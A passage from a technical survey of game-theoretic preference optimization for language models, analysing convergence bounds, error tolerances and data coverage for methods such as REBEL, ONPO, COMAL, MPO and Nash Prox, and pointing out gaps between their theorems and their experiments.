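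Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, replace exactness with a condition on the average error. They also regress on differences between two responses, one from π_t and one from a base distribution μ, such as an existing dataset or π_t itself. They assume only that the mean squared error of this regression, here called s, is small on the pairs that training samples. For a game with a reward r, they prove that at least one of the T policies comes within

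O(√(1/T) + √(C s))

of the average reward of any comparison policy π'. The coefficient C is the largest ratio π'(y)/μ(y), a simple measure of coverage.

The second term arises because the regret argument depends on the average error on responses from π', but training controls the squared error only on responses from μ. Switching from μ to π' multiplies the mean squared error by at most C, and the average error is at most the square root of the mean squared error. Suppose the root-mean-square error under μ is 0.01, so that s = 0.0001. If the opponent keeps the best tenth of the responses from μ, C is 10 and the term is 0.032, ignoring constant factors. If the opponent always gives one response that has a probability of one in a million under μ, C is 1,000,000 and the term is 10, which makes the bound useless.

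Gao and colleagues consider accuracy on every response an extremely strong condition that supervised learning cannot guarantee, and their own assumption is much closer to what a developer can measure. They also extend the method to preferences with cycles. With a fixed reward, at least one of the T policies must do well if they do well on average, but when preferences have cycles, every one of them can be easy to beat even though their mixture is not.

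### Why the average is awkward and the last policy cycles

Averaging the weights of T networks does not average their output distributions. To answer from π̄, a developer would have to store all T models and pick one at random for each response. Liu and colleagues know of no one who has done this with language models. The developer could instead train a single network to imitate the mixture, but if that network ends up κ nats from the mixture, the imitation error can add up to √(κ/2) to the exploitability.

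Developers therefore deploy the last policy, which can be much worse. Suppose that an equilibrium π* gives every response a positive probability, as in the three-response game. Every response then wins exactly half the time against π*, so P(π* ≻ π_t) is 1/2 whatever π_t is. Putting π* in place of π' in the KL equation gives

KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) = KL(π*‖π_t) + ln Z_t − η/2.

By Jensen's inequality, ln Z_t is larger than η/2 unless all responses do equally well against π_t. Every update therefore moves the policy away from the equilibrium. Smaller steps slow this drift without stopping it, and it is at most η²/8 nats per round.

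In a linear approximation near the equilibrium of the three-response game, with η = 0.04, the policy circles the equilibrium about once every 750 rounds, and its distance from the equilibrium grows by 2.7% per circuit. Because most of the movement is around the equilibrium, the policy's average over many circuits ends up close to it even though the policy itself moves away.

Liu and colleagues ran this game from the policy (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), which is 0.122 nats from the equilibrium and has an exploitability of 0.14. With exact win rates, the multiplicative weights update spiraled outward, as the argument predicts. They then gave the algorithms only sampled comparisons, but enough of them to make sampling noise small:

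- Iterative IPO, which fits log-ratios to comparison outcomes with a squared loss, cycled in the same way. Minimizing its loss exactly is equivalent to one multiplicative weights update.
- SPPO followed nearly the same path, so in this game its approximation of Z_t made little difference.
- Iterative DPO jumped between extreme policies. Each round trained the policy to give almost always the same answer, the next batch of comparisons showed that another answer beats it, and the cycle in the preferences kept this going.
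- INPO, a self-play method with a KL penalty, settled down, but at the regularized equilibrium.

The bound above guarantees that the average policy over 5,500 exact updates from the same starting point, with η = 0.04, has an exploitability of at most 0.0123. The last policy is still more than 0.122 nats from the equilibrium.

The last policy can converge to the equilibrium when preferences have no cycle. For example, it converges if a and b are the only responses and b beats a by m, because each exact update raises the log-odds of b by ηm.

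### Optimistic updates

The slow rate of 1/√T comes from the term η/8, which forces the steps to shrink as T grows. That term is needed for opponents who change their play abruptly. In self-play the opponent is a copy of the policy and changes slowly, so the previous round's win rates predict the next round's well.

Optimistic methods use this forecast. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, apply the idea to language models under the name ONPO. Their algorithm keeps an auxiliary policy π'_t and takes two steps from it in each round:

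π_t(y) ∝ π'_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_{t−1})), then π'_{t+1}(y) ∝ π'_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)).

The first step acts on the forecast, and the second records what actually happened. In effect, π_t counts the latest round twice.

Syrgkanis and colleagues showed in 2015 that the regret of such updates is at most

ln K/η + η Σ (largest change in any win rate)² − (1/η) Σ TV(π_t, π_{t−1})².

When the opponent's policy changes, no win rate changes by more than the total variation distance between the old and new policies. In self-play the opponent is the policy itself, so both move the same distance, and for η = 1/2 the negative sum outweighs the positive one. This leaves only (ln K)/η, so the exploitability of the average iterate is at most (2 ln K)/T.

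| Possible responses | Rounds for 0.01, ordinary update | Rounds for 0.01, optimistic update |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5,500 | 220 |
| 1,000 | 34,500 | 1,400 |
| All texts of 500 tokens | 29 million | 1.2 million |

The 1/T rate is right, but the constant is too small in Zhang and colleagues' bound for ONPO, which limits the duality gap to 4√D/T, where D is the largest possible KL divergence from the starting policy. Suppose that one response beats 999 others by a margin m, the 999 tie with one another, and training starts from the uniform policy with η = 1/2. After T = ln(1000)/m rounds, the winner's probability is only about 3%, so the average policy's duality gap is more than 13/T, which exceeds the printed bound of 10.5/T. The regret bound above gives 4D/T, which is 27.6/T here.

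The theorem assumes exact updates, and each round now needs two of them. Optimism should still reduce the effect of errors. Because η can stay at 1/2, a log-probability error of ξ acts like a payoff error of only 2ξ. By the same accounting as before, this adds roughly 4ξ to the exploitability. For ξ = 0.0001, the floor drops from 0.01 to about 0.0004.

The experiments with ONPO are far from meeting these conditions. Zhang and colleagues output the last policy, although their theorem covers the average, and they note that the last policy may not converge. They also used values of η between 67 and 200, whereas the theorem requires at most 1/2. At η = 100, an exact update would multiply the odds of a response with a 60% win rate by about 22,000 relative to one with a 50% win rate. A short fine-tuning run is unlikely to come close to that update.

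ONPO did well on benchmarks. Starting from a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, it reached a win rate of 42.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 35.3% for INPO, the best of the other methods. Zhang and colleagues think this agrees with their theory. But the benchmark compares a policy's answers with those of one fixed model, so the result doesn't measure how well the policy would do against its strongest opponent.

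### Turning the average into the last iterate

Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, found a general way to transfer guarantees for the average to the last iterate. Each player runs an ordinary learning algorithm in the background but plays the running average of that algorithm's policies. The background algorithm needs to know how each response does against the opponent's current background policy, which the opponent never plays. Because win rates are linear in the opponent's policy, the player can work this out. If U_t is a response's win rate against the average of the opponent's first t policies, then its win rate against policy t alone is

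t U_t − (t − 1) U_{t−1}.

The background algorithm thus receives the same payoffs as it would without the averaging. By construction, the last policy played is the average of the background policies. If the background algorithm is optimistic multiplicative weights, the exploitability of the last policy is at most (2 ln K)/T after T rounds, for every T, so T need not be fixed in advance.

For language models this only moves the difficulty, because someone still has to compute the running average, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. Reconstructing hidden payoffs matters most when two independent players see only their own results. A developer who controls both copies of the model can run the background algorithm directly and average at the end.

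The formula also amplifies errors. If each measured win rate is off by up to δ, the reconstructed one can be off by (2t − 1)δ, which is more than 400δ after 220 rounds. Cai and colleagues do prove a version for players who observe only the payoff of the action they took. It controls these errors by holding the t-th policy fixed for a number of plays proportional to t⁴. The error then shrinks like T^(−1/5), up to logarithmic factors, where T is the total number of plays, so halving it takes about 32 times as many plays. The result covers noise in the payoffs, but not a network that fails to represent the updated policy.

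### Linear convergence of the last iterate

Optimistic multiplicative weights can also converge without averaging. In a linear approximation near the equilibrium of the three-response game, with η = 1, the ordinary update increases the distance to equilibrium by 2.2% per round, while the optimistic update reduces it by 2.3%. The forecast makes the policy spiral inward instead of outward, so the error halves about every 30 rounds.

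In December 2025, Chen and colleagues proved that the error converges linearly, shrinking by a constant factor per round, in every preference game with a full-support equilibrium, which gives every response a positive probability. The step size must be less than 1/(2L), where L is the largest margin between any two responses. If there are many equilibria, the policy converges to the one closest to the starting point in KL divergence. An earlier proof by Wei and colleagues required a unique equilibrium, and its bounds depended exponentially on the constants of the game.

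The fast phase begins only after a burn-in phase, in which the policy may oscillate. The policy can also settle near an equilibrium among a few common responses while a better response is still very rare, and it then stays there until the better response becomes common. If that response starts with a probability of one in a million and beats the current policy by 0.1, this takes about 140 rounds with η = 1.

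The proven upper bound on the burn-in is much larger. It grows with K² and with the inverse sixth power of the smallest probability in the equilibrium. That probability is at most 1/K, so the bound grows at least like K⁸, or 10¹⁶ for 100 responses before other constants. Chen and colleagues say that their bounds are not tight, but some dependence on the particular game is unavoidable. Cai and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that the last iterate of this algorithm can converge arbitrarily slowly across the class of two-player zero-sum games.

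The full-support condition is the larger obstacle for language models. It requires every possible text, including gibberish, to win exactly half the time against the equilibrium policy. A single response that loses to all the others violates it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, when b beats a, there is no full-support equilibrium, yet the last policy converges at a linear rate. But the theorem gives no rate for games that have both preference cycles and clearly bad answers, which real prompts might produce.

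It also does not cover inexact updates. In the three-response game, a contraction of 2.3% per round suggests that repeated errors of size ξ could build up to roughly 40ξ near the equilibrium, but this estimate does not apply to the burn-in phase. Chen and colleagues avoid part of the problem by taking a single gradient step per update instead of solving a separate optimization problem. The step is exact if the policy has a separate parameter for each response and the loss samples pairs uniformly from all responses, but neither condition is feasible for text.

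Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm on random games with 10 responses, using a separate parameter for each, and with 100 responses, using a small neural network. In the smaller games it converged linearly every time. With the network, its duality gap was noisier but lower than that of the other methods. Three methods that solve an optimization problem in every round, including SPPO and ONPO, failed to converge even after an extensive search for good settings. Chen and colleagues suspect that the 10 gradient steps they allowed per problem were too few. More steps would have lengthened the runs, and these methods already took 3 to 10 times as long as the single-step ones. They did not have the resources to try the algorithm on a language model.

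## Bound the error when each game in a sequence is solved approximately

A smaller β reduces the bias from the KL penalty but makes the regularized game harder to solve. Proximal-point methods avoid this trade-off by solving a sequence of regularized games and making each solution the reference policy of the next game. The penalty then limits how far the policy moves in each stage, but not overall. If every solution is exact, the policy can reach an equilibrium of the original game. In practice every solution contains an error, and the final error depends on whether these errors shrink or accumulate over later stages.

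### A stage with an exact solution

Stage t starts from a policy π_t and uses it as the reference policy. The equilibrium of this game satisfies

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(P(y ≻ π_{t+1})/β).

The formula resembles a multiplicative weights update with η = 1/β, except that it uses win rates against the new policy instead of the old one. Since π_{t+1} appears on both sides, finding it means solving a game. Arkadi Nemirovski analyzed this scheme in 2004 for a wider class of problems. According to *Clairvoyant Regret Minimization* (2022), he called it a conceptual method because each step requires solving a hard problem, so it is unclear whether anyone can implement it.

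Taking the logarithm, averaging over the responses of an opponent π' and subtracting the average over the responses of π_{t+1} gives

P(π' ≻ π_{t+1}) − 1/2 = β [KL(π'‖π_t) − KL(π'‖π_{t+1}) − KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t)].

Now let π' be an equilibrium π* of the original game. It wins at least half the time against every policy, so the left side is at least zero and

KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π*‖π_t) − KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t).

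No exact stage increases the KL divergence from π*, whatever the value of β.

In the three-response game with β = 0.1, one exact stage from the uniform policy reduces this divergence from 0.0086 to 0.0016 nats and the exploitability from 0.033 to 0.012. The next two stages reduce the exploitability to about 0.006 and then 0.002. Near the equilibrium, each stage multiplies the distance to it by about 0.43. A multiplicative weights update with the corresponding step size, η = 10, would multiply that distance by 2.3.

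The same equation bounds the average policy. Adding up T stages cancels most of the KL terms and leaves

P(π' ≻ π̄) ≤ 1/2 + β KL(π'‖π₁)/T.

With three responses and β = 0.1, 11 stages guarantee that the average policy has an exploitability of at most 0.01. The ordinary update needed 5,500 rounds, but each stage here requires solving a whole game.

Nemirovski also found a way to avoid solving each game. If β is large, a developer can compute the best response to π_t, then the best response to that policy, and so on. Each repetition divides the distance between successive policies by at least 2β, so the process converges for β above 1/2. He proved that two repetitions per stage are enough to keep the 1/T rate for the average, which gives the algorithm called mirror prox. For β = 0.1 the argument gives no guarantee, and each stage needs a solver that takes smaller steps.

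### COMAL with exact solutions

Liu and colleagues turned the conceptual method into COMAL, a training method for language models. Their Theorem 1 assumes that the original game has an equilibrium that assigns positive probability to every response the initial policy can produce. They prove that if every stage is solved exactly, the KL divergence from this equilibrium never increases, and the sequence of policies converges to an equilibrium of the original game.

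The proof uses the inequality above to show that the terms KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t) have a finite sum, so the changes in the policy shrink toward zero. Because the KL divergence from the full-support equilibrium stays bounded, no response's probability can approach zero. Some subsequence of the policies therefore converges to a policy that gives every response a positive probability and that a further stage would leave unchanged. For such a policy, the factor exp(P(y ≻ π)/β) must be the same for every response, so every response wins exactly half the time against it, which makes it an equilibrium. The KL divergence from this limit never increases either, so the whole sequence converges to it.

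The full-support assumption prevents the sequence from getting stuck at a policy that isn't an equilibrium. If b beats a, always answering a is not an equilibrium, but a stage that starts from that policy can't leave it, because the stage can't give probability to a response that has none. Liu and colleagues call the assumption mild, since earlier papers assumed bounds on the log-ratios between the trained and initial policies. For a language model, the assumption is as demanding here as it was for optimistic updates.

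If b beats a by a margin m, the policy again converges even though there is no full-support equilibrium, because each stage solved exactly raises the log-odds of b by m/β. The example also shows that if β changes between stages, the sum of 1/β over the stages has to grow without limit for the policy to converge to the equilibrium. Liu and colleagues note that the monotonicity result allows any positive β at each stage, but if β doubles at every stage, the total increase in the log-odds is finite and the policy doesn't converge to the equilibrium.

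Neither Theorem 1 nor its proof gives a convergence rate for COMAL, the nested method. Liu and colleagues prove a linear rate elsewhere in the paper, but only for the solver inside one regularized game. They add that a single game with β proportional to the target error ε needs roughly 1/ε² updates, but this does not bound the number of stages COMAL needs. The full-support assumption does not rule out a rate, since Chen and colleagues prove one for optimistic updates under the same assumption.

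### COMAL with approximate solutions

In the main text, Liu and colleagues say that approximate solutions are enough if each stage makes sufficient progress. The appendix gives the exact condition. Let π̃_{t+1} be the exact solution of the stage that starts from π_t. Theorem 3 requires

KL(π̃_{t+1}‖π_{t+1}) ≤ c²/(9t⁴), with c = p exp(−(D + 2)/p).

Here p is the smallest probability that the full-support equilibrium gives to any response. D is the number of responses times ln(1/p₁), where p₁ is the smallest probability under the initial policy. (A sentence before the theorem gives the limit as c/(3t²), but that limit applies to the square root of the divergence.) Under this condition, the last policy again converges to an equilibrium of the original game.

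The proof has four steps:

1. By the earlier inequality, the exact solution π̃_{t+1} is at least as close to π* as π_t is.
2. Replacing π̃_{t+1} by the actual solution can undo some of this progress, but by no more than 1/t².
3. The sum of 1/t² over all stages is less than 2, so the KL divergence from π* never rises more than 2 above its starting value. This keeps every probability away from zero, which step 2 needs at the next stage.
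4. The moves shrink to zero, so the argument for exact solutions shows that some subsequence converges to an equilibrium. The errors that remain after a late stage add up to almost nothing, so the whole sequence converges.

In step 2, the printed proof incorrectly bounds the largest log-ratio between the exact and actual solutions by the KL divergence divided by c. The log-ratio can be much larger, because it is on the order of the square root of the divergence. For example, if the exact solution is (0.5, 0.5) and the actual one is (0.49, 0.51), the divergence is 0.0002 but the largest log-ratio is 0.02. With the correct bound, the loss at each stage is still less than 1/t², so the theorem holds under its stated condition.

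The square root is also the reason the tolerance shrinks like 1/t⁴. A KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so this tolerance allows distances that shrink like 1/t², which have a finite sum. A tolerance of 1/t² would allow distances of 1/t, whose sum is infinite. Rockafellar used the same kind of condition in his 1976 analysis of the proximal-point method, which converges if the distances between the exact and approximate solutions have a finite sum.

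The constant c makes the condition extremely strict. In the three-response game with a uniform start, p is 3/11 and D is 3.3, so c is about 10⁻⁹. The divergence at the first stage can then be at most about 10⁻¹⁹ nats, so each probability must be accurate to about one part in two billion. At the tenth stage, the limit is 10,000 times smaller.

A solver can meet even this condition with multiplicative weights updates that also pull each new policy toward the reference policy. If these updates are exact, the error shrinks exponentially. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) proves that, with a small enough step size, one exact update of a regularized game multiplies the KL divergence from the game's equilibrium by at most 1 − ηβ. With β = 0.1 and η = 0.38, about 1,000 updates are enough for the first stage. With 1,000 possible responses, the same calculation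 gives more than 350 million updates. A solver with noisy updates cannot meet the condition once the required tolerance falls below its error floor.

Theorem 3 gives no rate either. Its condition limits how much the errors can undo but does not establish how much a stage gains.

### Magnetic Preference Optimization

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, developed a closely related method, MPO, at about the same time. They call the reference policy a magnet and write α for β. Liu and colleagues say their theory differs from this work because MPO's convergence results require an exact solution of every regularized game.

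That is true of the two convergence theorems in the main text of the MPO paper. Theorem 3.4 covers the sequence of exact solutions. Wang and colleagues show that each new solution is strictly closer to the original game's set of equilibria, unless the previous one already belongs to it. They then use a compactness argument to show that the distance goes to zero, which again gives no rate. Theorem 3.7 covers a version that moves the reference policy after a fixed number of updates. Its proof lets that number go to infinity, which makes each solution exact. The linear rate in the abstract applies to each regularized game, not to convergence to an equilibrium of the original game.

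An appendix to the paper covers approximate solutions. By Theorem F.4, the duality gap of the last policy after N stages is at most a constant times 1/√N, so halving this bound takes four times as many stages. This gives a convergence rate for the original game, which COMAL's theorems do not.

However, the theorem does not apply to the KL penalty that MPO uses in training. The theorem assumes that the gradient of the function behind the penalty changes at a bounded rate. For the KL divergence, this gradient contains ln π(y), which changes arbitrarily fast as π(y) approaches zero. The proof instead uses half the squared Euclidean distance. With that penalty, if a stage is solved from two different reference policies, the solutions are never farther apart than the references. The steps between policies therefore never get longer when each stage is solved exactly. Since the squares of the steps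 also have a finite sum, the Nth step is at most on the order of 1/√N. The duality gap is at most proportional to the step's length.

The inner tolerance also has to shrink as N grows. The proof assumes that the error of each solution is at most 1/N^k times the distance from the old reference policy to the exact solution. Wang and colleagues leave the constant k open, but the last line of their proof uses k = 4. With that value, their rate for the inner solver implies about 1,500 exact updates per stage for 100 stages of the three-response game with β = 0.1.

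Theorem 3 of COMAL covers approximate solutions with the KL penalty but gives no convergence rate. Theorem F.4 of MPO gives a rate for approximate solutions with a different penalty. Neither theorem allows the same inner tolerance at every stage of an unlimited run.

### A fixed regularized target

A constant tolerance is enough if the goal is the regularized equilibrium instead of the original game's equilibrium. Tiapkin and colleagues keep the penalty of β toward the reference policy throughout training and add a second penalty of β/η toward the latest solution, where η is the step size of the outer loop. At each stage the two penalties act like a single penalty of β(1 + 1/η) toward a mixture of the two policies, so the inner game is easier to solve than the regularized game.

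With exact solutions, their argument gives

β(1 + 1/η) KL(π_β‖π_{t+1}) ≤ (β/η) KL(π_β‖π_t).

Each stage therefore divides the divergence by at least 1 + η. The divergence shrinks because the fixed penalty adds β on the left. COMAL and MPO have no fixed penalty, so the coefficients on the two sides are equal, and the same argument shows only that the divergence does not grow.

Tiapkin and colleagues measure the error of a stage by how far the solution is from satisfying its own equilibrium condition. At an exact solution, each response's win rate minus its penalty terms is the same for all responses. For an approximate solution, these values differ. The residual ε_PP is the square of half the difference between the largest and smallest value, averaged over prompts. If it stays below the same limit at every stage, Proposition 1 gives

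KL(π_β‖π_k) ≤ (1 + η/2)^(−k) KL(π_β‖π₀) + 2ε_PP/β².

The first term vanishes as the number of stages k grows, and the second is an error floor. With β = 0.1, a floor of 0.01 nats requires ε_PP = 0.00005. Since ε_PP is a square, the values can differ by 1.4 percentage points of win rate. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.01 nats adds at most 0.07 to the exploitability in the original game, on top of the bias from the fixed penalty.

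The full version of the proposition, in the appendix, also bounds the regularized exploitability, with a much larger floor:

(2 + 2/β³ + 4/(ηβ) + 6/β²) ε_PP.

With β = 0.1 and η = 1, the factor is about 2,640. A regularized exploitability of 0.01 then requires an ε_PP of about 0.000004, so the values can differ by at most 0.4 percentage points.

### From inner exploitability to the residual

A solver usually comes with a bound on the exploitability of the inner game, not on the residual. Theorem 2 of Tiapkin and colleagues connects the two. Their inner solver adjusts the parameters of the policy by gradient steps, and the conversion uses two facts about this gradient:

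- If the objective is smooth, a policy close to the best response must have a small gradient. The squared gradient is at most 2L times the inner exploitability ε_in, where L measures how fast the gradient can change.
- Under a further assumption about how the parameters control the policy, the residual is at most a constant times the squared gradient.

Together these give ε_PP = O(ε_in). Theorem 2 then sets the inner exploitability proportional to the target error ε. After O(log(1/ε)) stages, the regularized exploitability is, with high probability, of order ε plus a term for what the network cannot represent.

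The constant in the second step can be very large. When each response has its own parameter, the gradient with respect to that parameter is proportional to the response's probability. Recovering the residual means dividing by this probability, so the constant contains 1/p², where p is now the smallest probability of any response under the current policy. If the rarest response has a probability of one in a million, 1/p² is 10¹².

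Such a gap can occur. Suppose that β = 0.1 and η = 1, so the combined penalty is 0.2, and that the solver has found the best response except that it gives one response a probability of 10⁻⁶ instead of about 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. The inner exploitability is only about 10⁻⁷, because that response almost never occurs. But its log-probability is off by 1, so the residual is (0.2/2)² = 0.01, 200 times the limit for a floor of 0.01 nats.

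### Constant and shrinking tolerances

A simple calculation shows the difference between a fixed and a moving target. Suppose each stage multiplies the existing error by q and adds at most 0.001. If q is 0.9, the error settles at or below 0.001/(1 − 0.9) = 0.01. If q is 1, 100 stages can add 0.1, and 1,000 stages can add 1. The total stays bounded for q = 1 only if the added errors shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. If stage t adds 0.001/t², for example, the total never exceeds 0.0017.

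The residual makes it possible to apply this to a moving reference policy. Let ρ_t be the difference between the largest and smallest value of P(y ≻ π_{t+1}) − β ln(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)). An exact solution has ρ_t = 0. For an approximate one, the equation for a stage becomes

P(π' ≻ π_{t+1}) − 1/2 ≤ β [KL(π'‖π_t) − KL(π'‖π_{t+1}) − KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t)] + ρ_t.

Applying it to an equilibrium π* and using Pinsker's inequality shows that the square root of the KL divergence can grow by at most ρ_t/(√2 β) per stage. The divergence therefore stays bounded if the sum of the ρ_t is finite, and the tiny constant c is not needed.

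For β = 0.1 and a fixed target, a ρ of 0.014 at every stage guarantees an eventual divergence of at most 0.01 nats. With the same β and a moving reference policy that starts at the equilibrium, the same guarantee after 100 stages requires a ρ of 0.00014.

The average policy is less sensitive. Adding up the inequality over T stages gives

ε(π̄) ≤ β ln K/T + the average of ρ_t,

for a uniform start with K responses. Here the errors average out instead of accumulating, so a constant ρ of 0.005 adds at most 0.005 to the exploitability. The shrinking tolerance is the price of a guarantee for the last policy.

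Errors sometimes accumulate more slowly than in the worst case. In the three-response game with β = 0.1, each stage shrinks small deviations to 43% of their size, so constant errors would leave a floor there too. But this shrinkage comes from the cycle in the preferences, and its strength depends on the margins. If all margins were a tenth as large, each stage would leave 98% of a deviation, and repeated errors could build up to 47 times the error of a single stage. A developer who doesn't know the margins therefore can't count on the faster shrinkage.

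### Choose the penalty, the tolerance and the stopping test

The developer first has to choose the target. If staying close to the original reference policy is valuable in itself, a fixed penalty does this and allows a constant tolerance, but the developer has to accept the bias it introduces in the original game. If the win rate against every opponent matters more, the reference policy has to be updated during the sequence.

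With a moving reference policy, a smaller β means fewer stages, but each game is harder to solve. The table gives a rough count for the three-response game. It uses the contraction factor of 1 − ηβ per exact update from *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* and the largest step size that the paper's proof allows.

| β | Stages to cut the distance tenfold | Updates per stage to cut the inner KL hundredfold | Total updates |
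|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 3 | 324 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 118 | 354 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 11,500 | 11,500 |

Setting β to 1 or 0.1 takes about the same amount of computation, but β = 1 needs 36 times as many stages, and each stage can add an error. A β of 0.01 makes the single game very slow to solve. A reasonable starting point is therefore a β somewhat below the typical margin between responses, which is 0.3 to 0.4 in this game. For a fixed target, the original β determines the bias, and the developer can only choose η. Tiapkin and colleagues point out that their bound seems to be best at an infinite η, which would finish in one stage, but that stage would be the original regularized game with no extra penalty to make it easier.

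The tolerance follows from the error that the developer is willing to accept:

- For a fixed target with an acceptable floor of F nats, ε_PP must be at most β²F/2.
- For a moving reference policy and a planned number of stages N, decide how much the square root of the KL divergence may grow in total, and call this G. Then ρ must be at most √2 βG/N at each stage.
- If the number of stages is open, let ρ shrink like 1/t², so that the total stays finite.

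At the end of each stage, the developer should check the residual before moving the reference policy. If it is too large, the same game needs more updates. Once it is small enough, the following bound provides a stopping test for a moving reference policy:

ε(π_{t+1}) ≤ β [max over y of ln(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) − KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t)] + ρ_t.

The first term is the same expression as the bias from the KL penalty, with π_t as the reference policy. In the three-response game with exact solutions and β = 0.1, this term is 0.012 after one stage and about 0.006 after two. A developer with a target of 0.01 could stop after the second stage if ρ_t is at most 0.004.

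Both terms are necessary. A policy may barely change during a stage because it is near an equilibrium or because the optimizer has stalled, and only the residual distinguishes the two cases. For a language model, neither maximum can be computed over all possible texts, but a single sampled text can still show that training should continue. If β times its log-ratio, minus β times the KL divergence, exceeds the target by more than ρ_t, the policy is too exploitable. Passing the test on a sample proves much less, because the sample may not include the worst response.

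### How the practical versions differ

For language models, Liu and colleagues solve each game with INPO, the self-play method with a KL penalty, and update the reference policy after every six rounds. Their main runs have 18 rounds, so only three stages. Theorem 3 would require the third solution to be 81 times as accurate as the first, but every stage gets the same number of rounds. Liu and colleagues don't measure how close each solution is to the equilibrium of its game.

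The theory also doesn't cover the step sizes. Liu and colleagues set ηβ to 1/3, but their convergence theorem for the inner solver requires η ≤ β/(β² + 0.5). Both can hold only if β is at least 0.5. In the runs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, β was about 0.0007 in the first stage and 0.03 in the other two. Even if each round multiplied the KL divergence by 1 − ηβ = 2/3, about 9% of it would remain after six rounds. They raised β after the first stage because the other iterative methods deteriorated quickly after six rounds with the weaker penalty. The monotonicity result allows this change only if each game is solved exactly.

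The practical version of MPO differs more fundamentally. During a stage, Wang and colleagues compare the policy's responses with those of the reference policy, and at the end they replace both the opponent and the reference policy with the current policy. The opponent therefore stays frozen while the policy trains. If training ran until it converged, the result would be

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(P(y ≻ π_t)/β),

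with win rates against the old policy. This is exactly one multiplicative weights update with η = 1/β, the update that moves away from the equilibrium in the three-response game. Solving each stage more accurately would bring the method closer to this update and not to the conceptual method in the theorems. Wang and colleagues give a practical reason for moving the reference policy on a schedule, which is that it is hard to tell when a policy has reached the equilibrium of its game.

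Nash Prox, the practical version of the method, has no separate stages. Its second reference policy uses a moving average of the trained network's parameters, which moves a fraction κ of the way toward the current parameters after every gradient step. Tiapkin and colleagues treat 1/κ as the approximate number of gradient steps per stage. Proposition 1, however, assumes that the reference policy stays fixed until the residual is small, and Nash Prox never checks the residual. Averaging the parameters also does not average the policies.

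In their experiment on a synthetic preference game, the best setting had a second penalty ten times the first (η = 0.1) and a κ that decreased over time as 1/(0.3t + 1). They estimate that this corresponds to about three stages. Proposition 1 guarantees that the KL divergence shrinks by a factor of 1/1.05 per stage, which removes only about 14% of the initial divergence over three stages. Nash Prox still had the lowest regularized exploitability of the methods they compared, so the proposition can't account for most of its progress.

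## Carry the guarantee over to the true preferences

A solver's guarantee holds under the preference model P̂, but people judge the final policy by the true preferences P. The remaining step is to bound how much an opponent can gain from the difference between P̂ and P.

### A preference model that is accurate on every pair

Suppose that P̂ is within δ of P on every pair of responses. A win rate is an average over pairs, so replacing P̂ by P changes it by at most δ. If π is an ε-equilibrium under P̂, then for every opponent π'

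P(π' ≻ π) ≤ P̂(π' ≻ π) + δ ≤ 1/2 + ε + δ,

so π is an (ε + δ)-equilibrium under P. The same holds in the regularized game, because the penalties don't depend on the preferences.

The bound cannot be improved in general. If b beats a by a margin of δ but P̂ calls it a tie, always answering a is an exact equilibrium under P̂ and has exploitability δ under P. But often the loss is smaller, because only errors against the responses that π gives matter:

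ε(π) ≤ ε̂(π) + max over y of the average of P(y ≻ y') − P̂(y ≻ y'), with y' drawn from π.

Here ε̂ is the exploitability under P̂. In the earlier example, P̂ puts the probability that a beats c at 0.6 instead of 0.8. The largest error is 0.2, but the learned equilibrium plays c only 4/9 of the time, so the added term is 0.2 × 4/9 ≈ 0.089, which is exactly the policy's exploitability under the true preferences.

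For three responses, a developer can measure every pair. By Hoeffding's inequality, 24,000 comparisons of each pair are enough to estimate all three probabilities to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. With 1,000 responses there are 499,500 pairs, and the same guarantee requires 42 billion comparisons in total. Developers therefore fit a model that generalizes from some pairs to others and check its average error.

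### Why a small average error is not enough

Suppose the reference policy gives response z with a probability of one in a million. z actually beats every other response every time, but P̂ gives it a 50% chance against each. If annotators compare pairs drawn from the reference policy, P̂ is wrong by 0.5 on two pairs in a million, so its root-mean-square error is only 0.0007. A test set of 10,000 such pairs has a 2% chance of containing z. Yet if the learned equilibrium never gives z, an opponent who always gives z wins every time.

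The reverse error is just as harmful. If z wrongly beats every other response under P̂, the solver will find z and move all the probability to it. Optimization selects responses with high estimated win rates, and some of those rates are high only because the estimate is wrong.

### Unilateral coverage

Data that cover the best policy can be enough to maximize a reward, but in a game, covering the equilibrium policy is not enough. Suppose a and b are the only responses, and the data compare a with a and b with b, but never a with b. In one possible world, a beats b 70% of the time, and in another, b beats a 70% of the time. The data cover the equilibrium policy played against itself in both worlds. They also look the same in both, because every comparison is between identical responses and either side is equally likely to win.

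Any method must therefore return the same policy in both worlds. If that policy answers a with probability p, its exploitability is 0.2(1 − p) in the first world and 0.2p in the second. At least one of these values is 0.1 or more, no matter how many comparisons the data contain.

The missing comparison is between the equilibrium response and a deviation from it. Unilateral coverage requires the data to be informative about all such pairs. For each pair, the coverage ratio defined earlier measures how much models that agree on the data can still disagree. The unilateral coefficient C_uni averages this ratio over pairs with one response from the equilibrium and the other from a deviating policy, then takes the largest average across deviating policies. *Beyond Pessimism*, by Zhang and colleagues, uses the equilibrium of the regularized game.

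If annotators in the three-response game compare pairs drawn uniformly at random, each pair of different responses makes up 2/9 of the data. The ratio is 9/2 for each of these pairs if the candidate models can set the three probabilities independently. With β = 0.1, the worst deviation is to b, so C_uni = 4.5 × (0.337 + 0.379) ≈ 3.2.

The coefficient depends heavily on the choice of pairs. Suppose there are 1,000 responses and the equilibrium always gives one of them. Random pairs give a C_uni of about 500,000. Comparing this one response equally often with each of the others gives 999, but the developer would have to know the winner in advance to collect such data. A model that generalizes well can reduce the coefficient much further, because two candidates that agree on the data then cannot disagree freely elsewhere.

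### Pessimistic estimates

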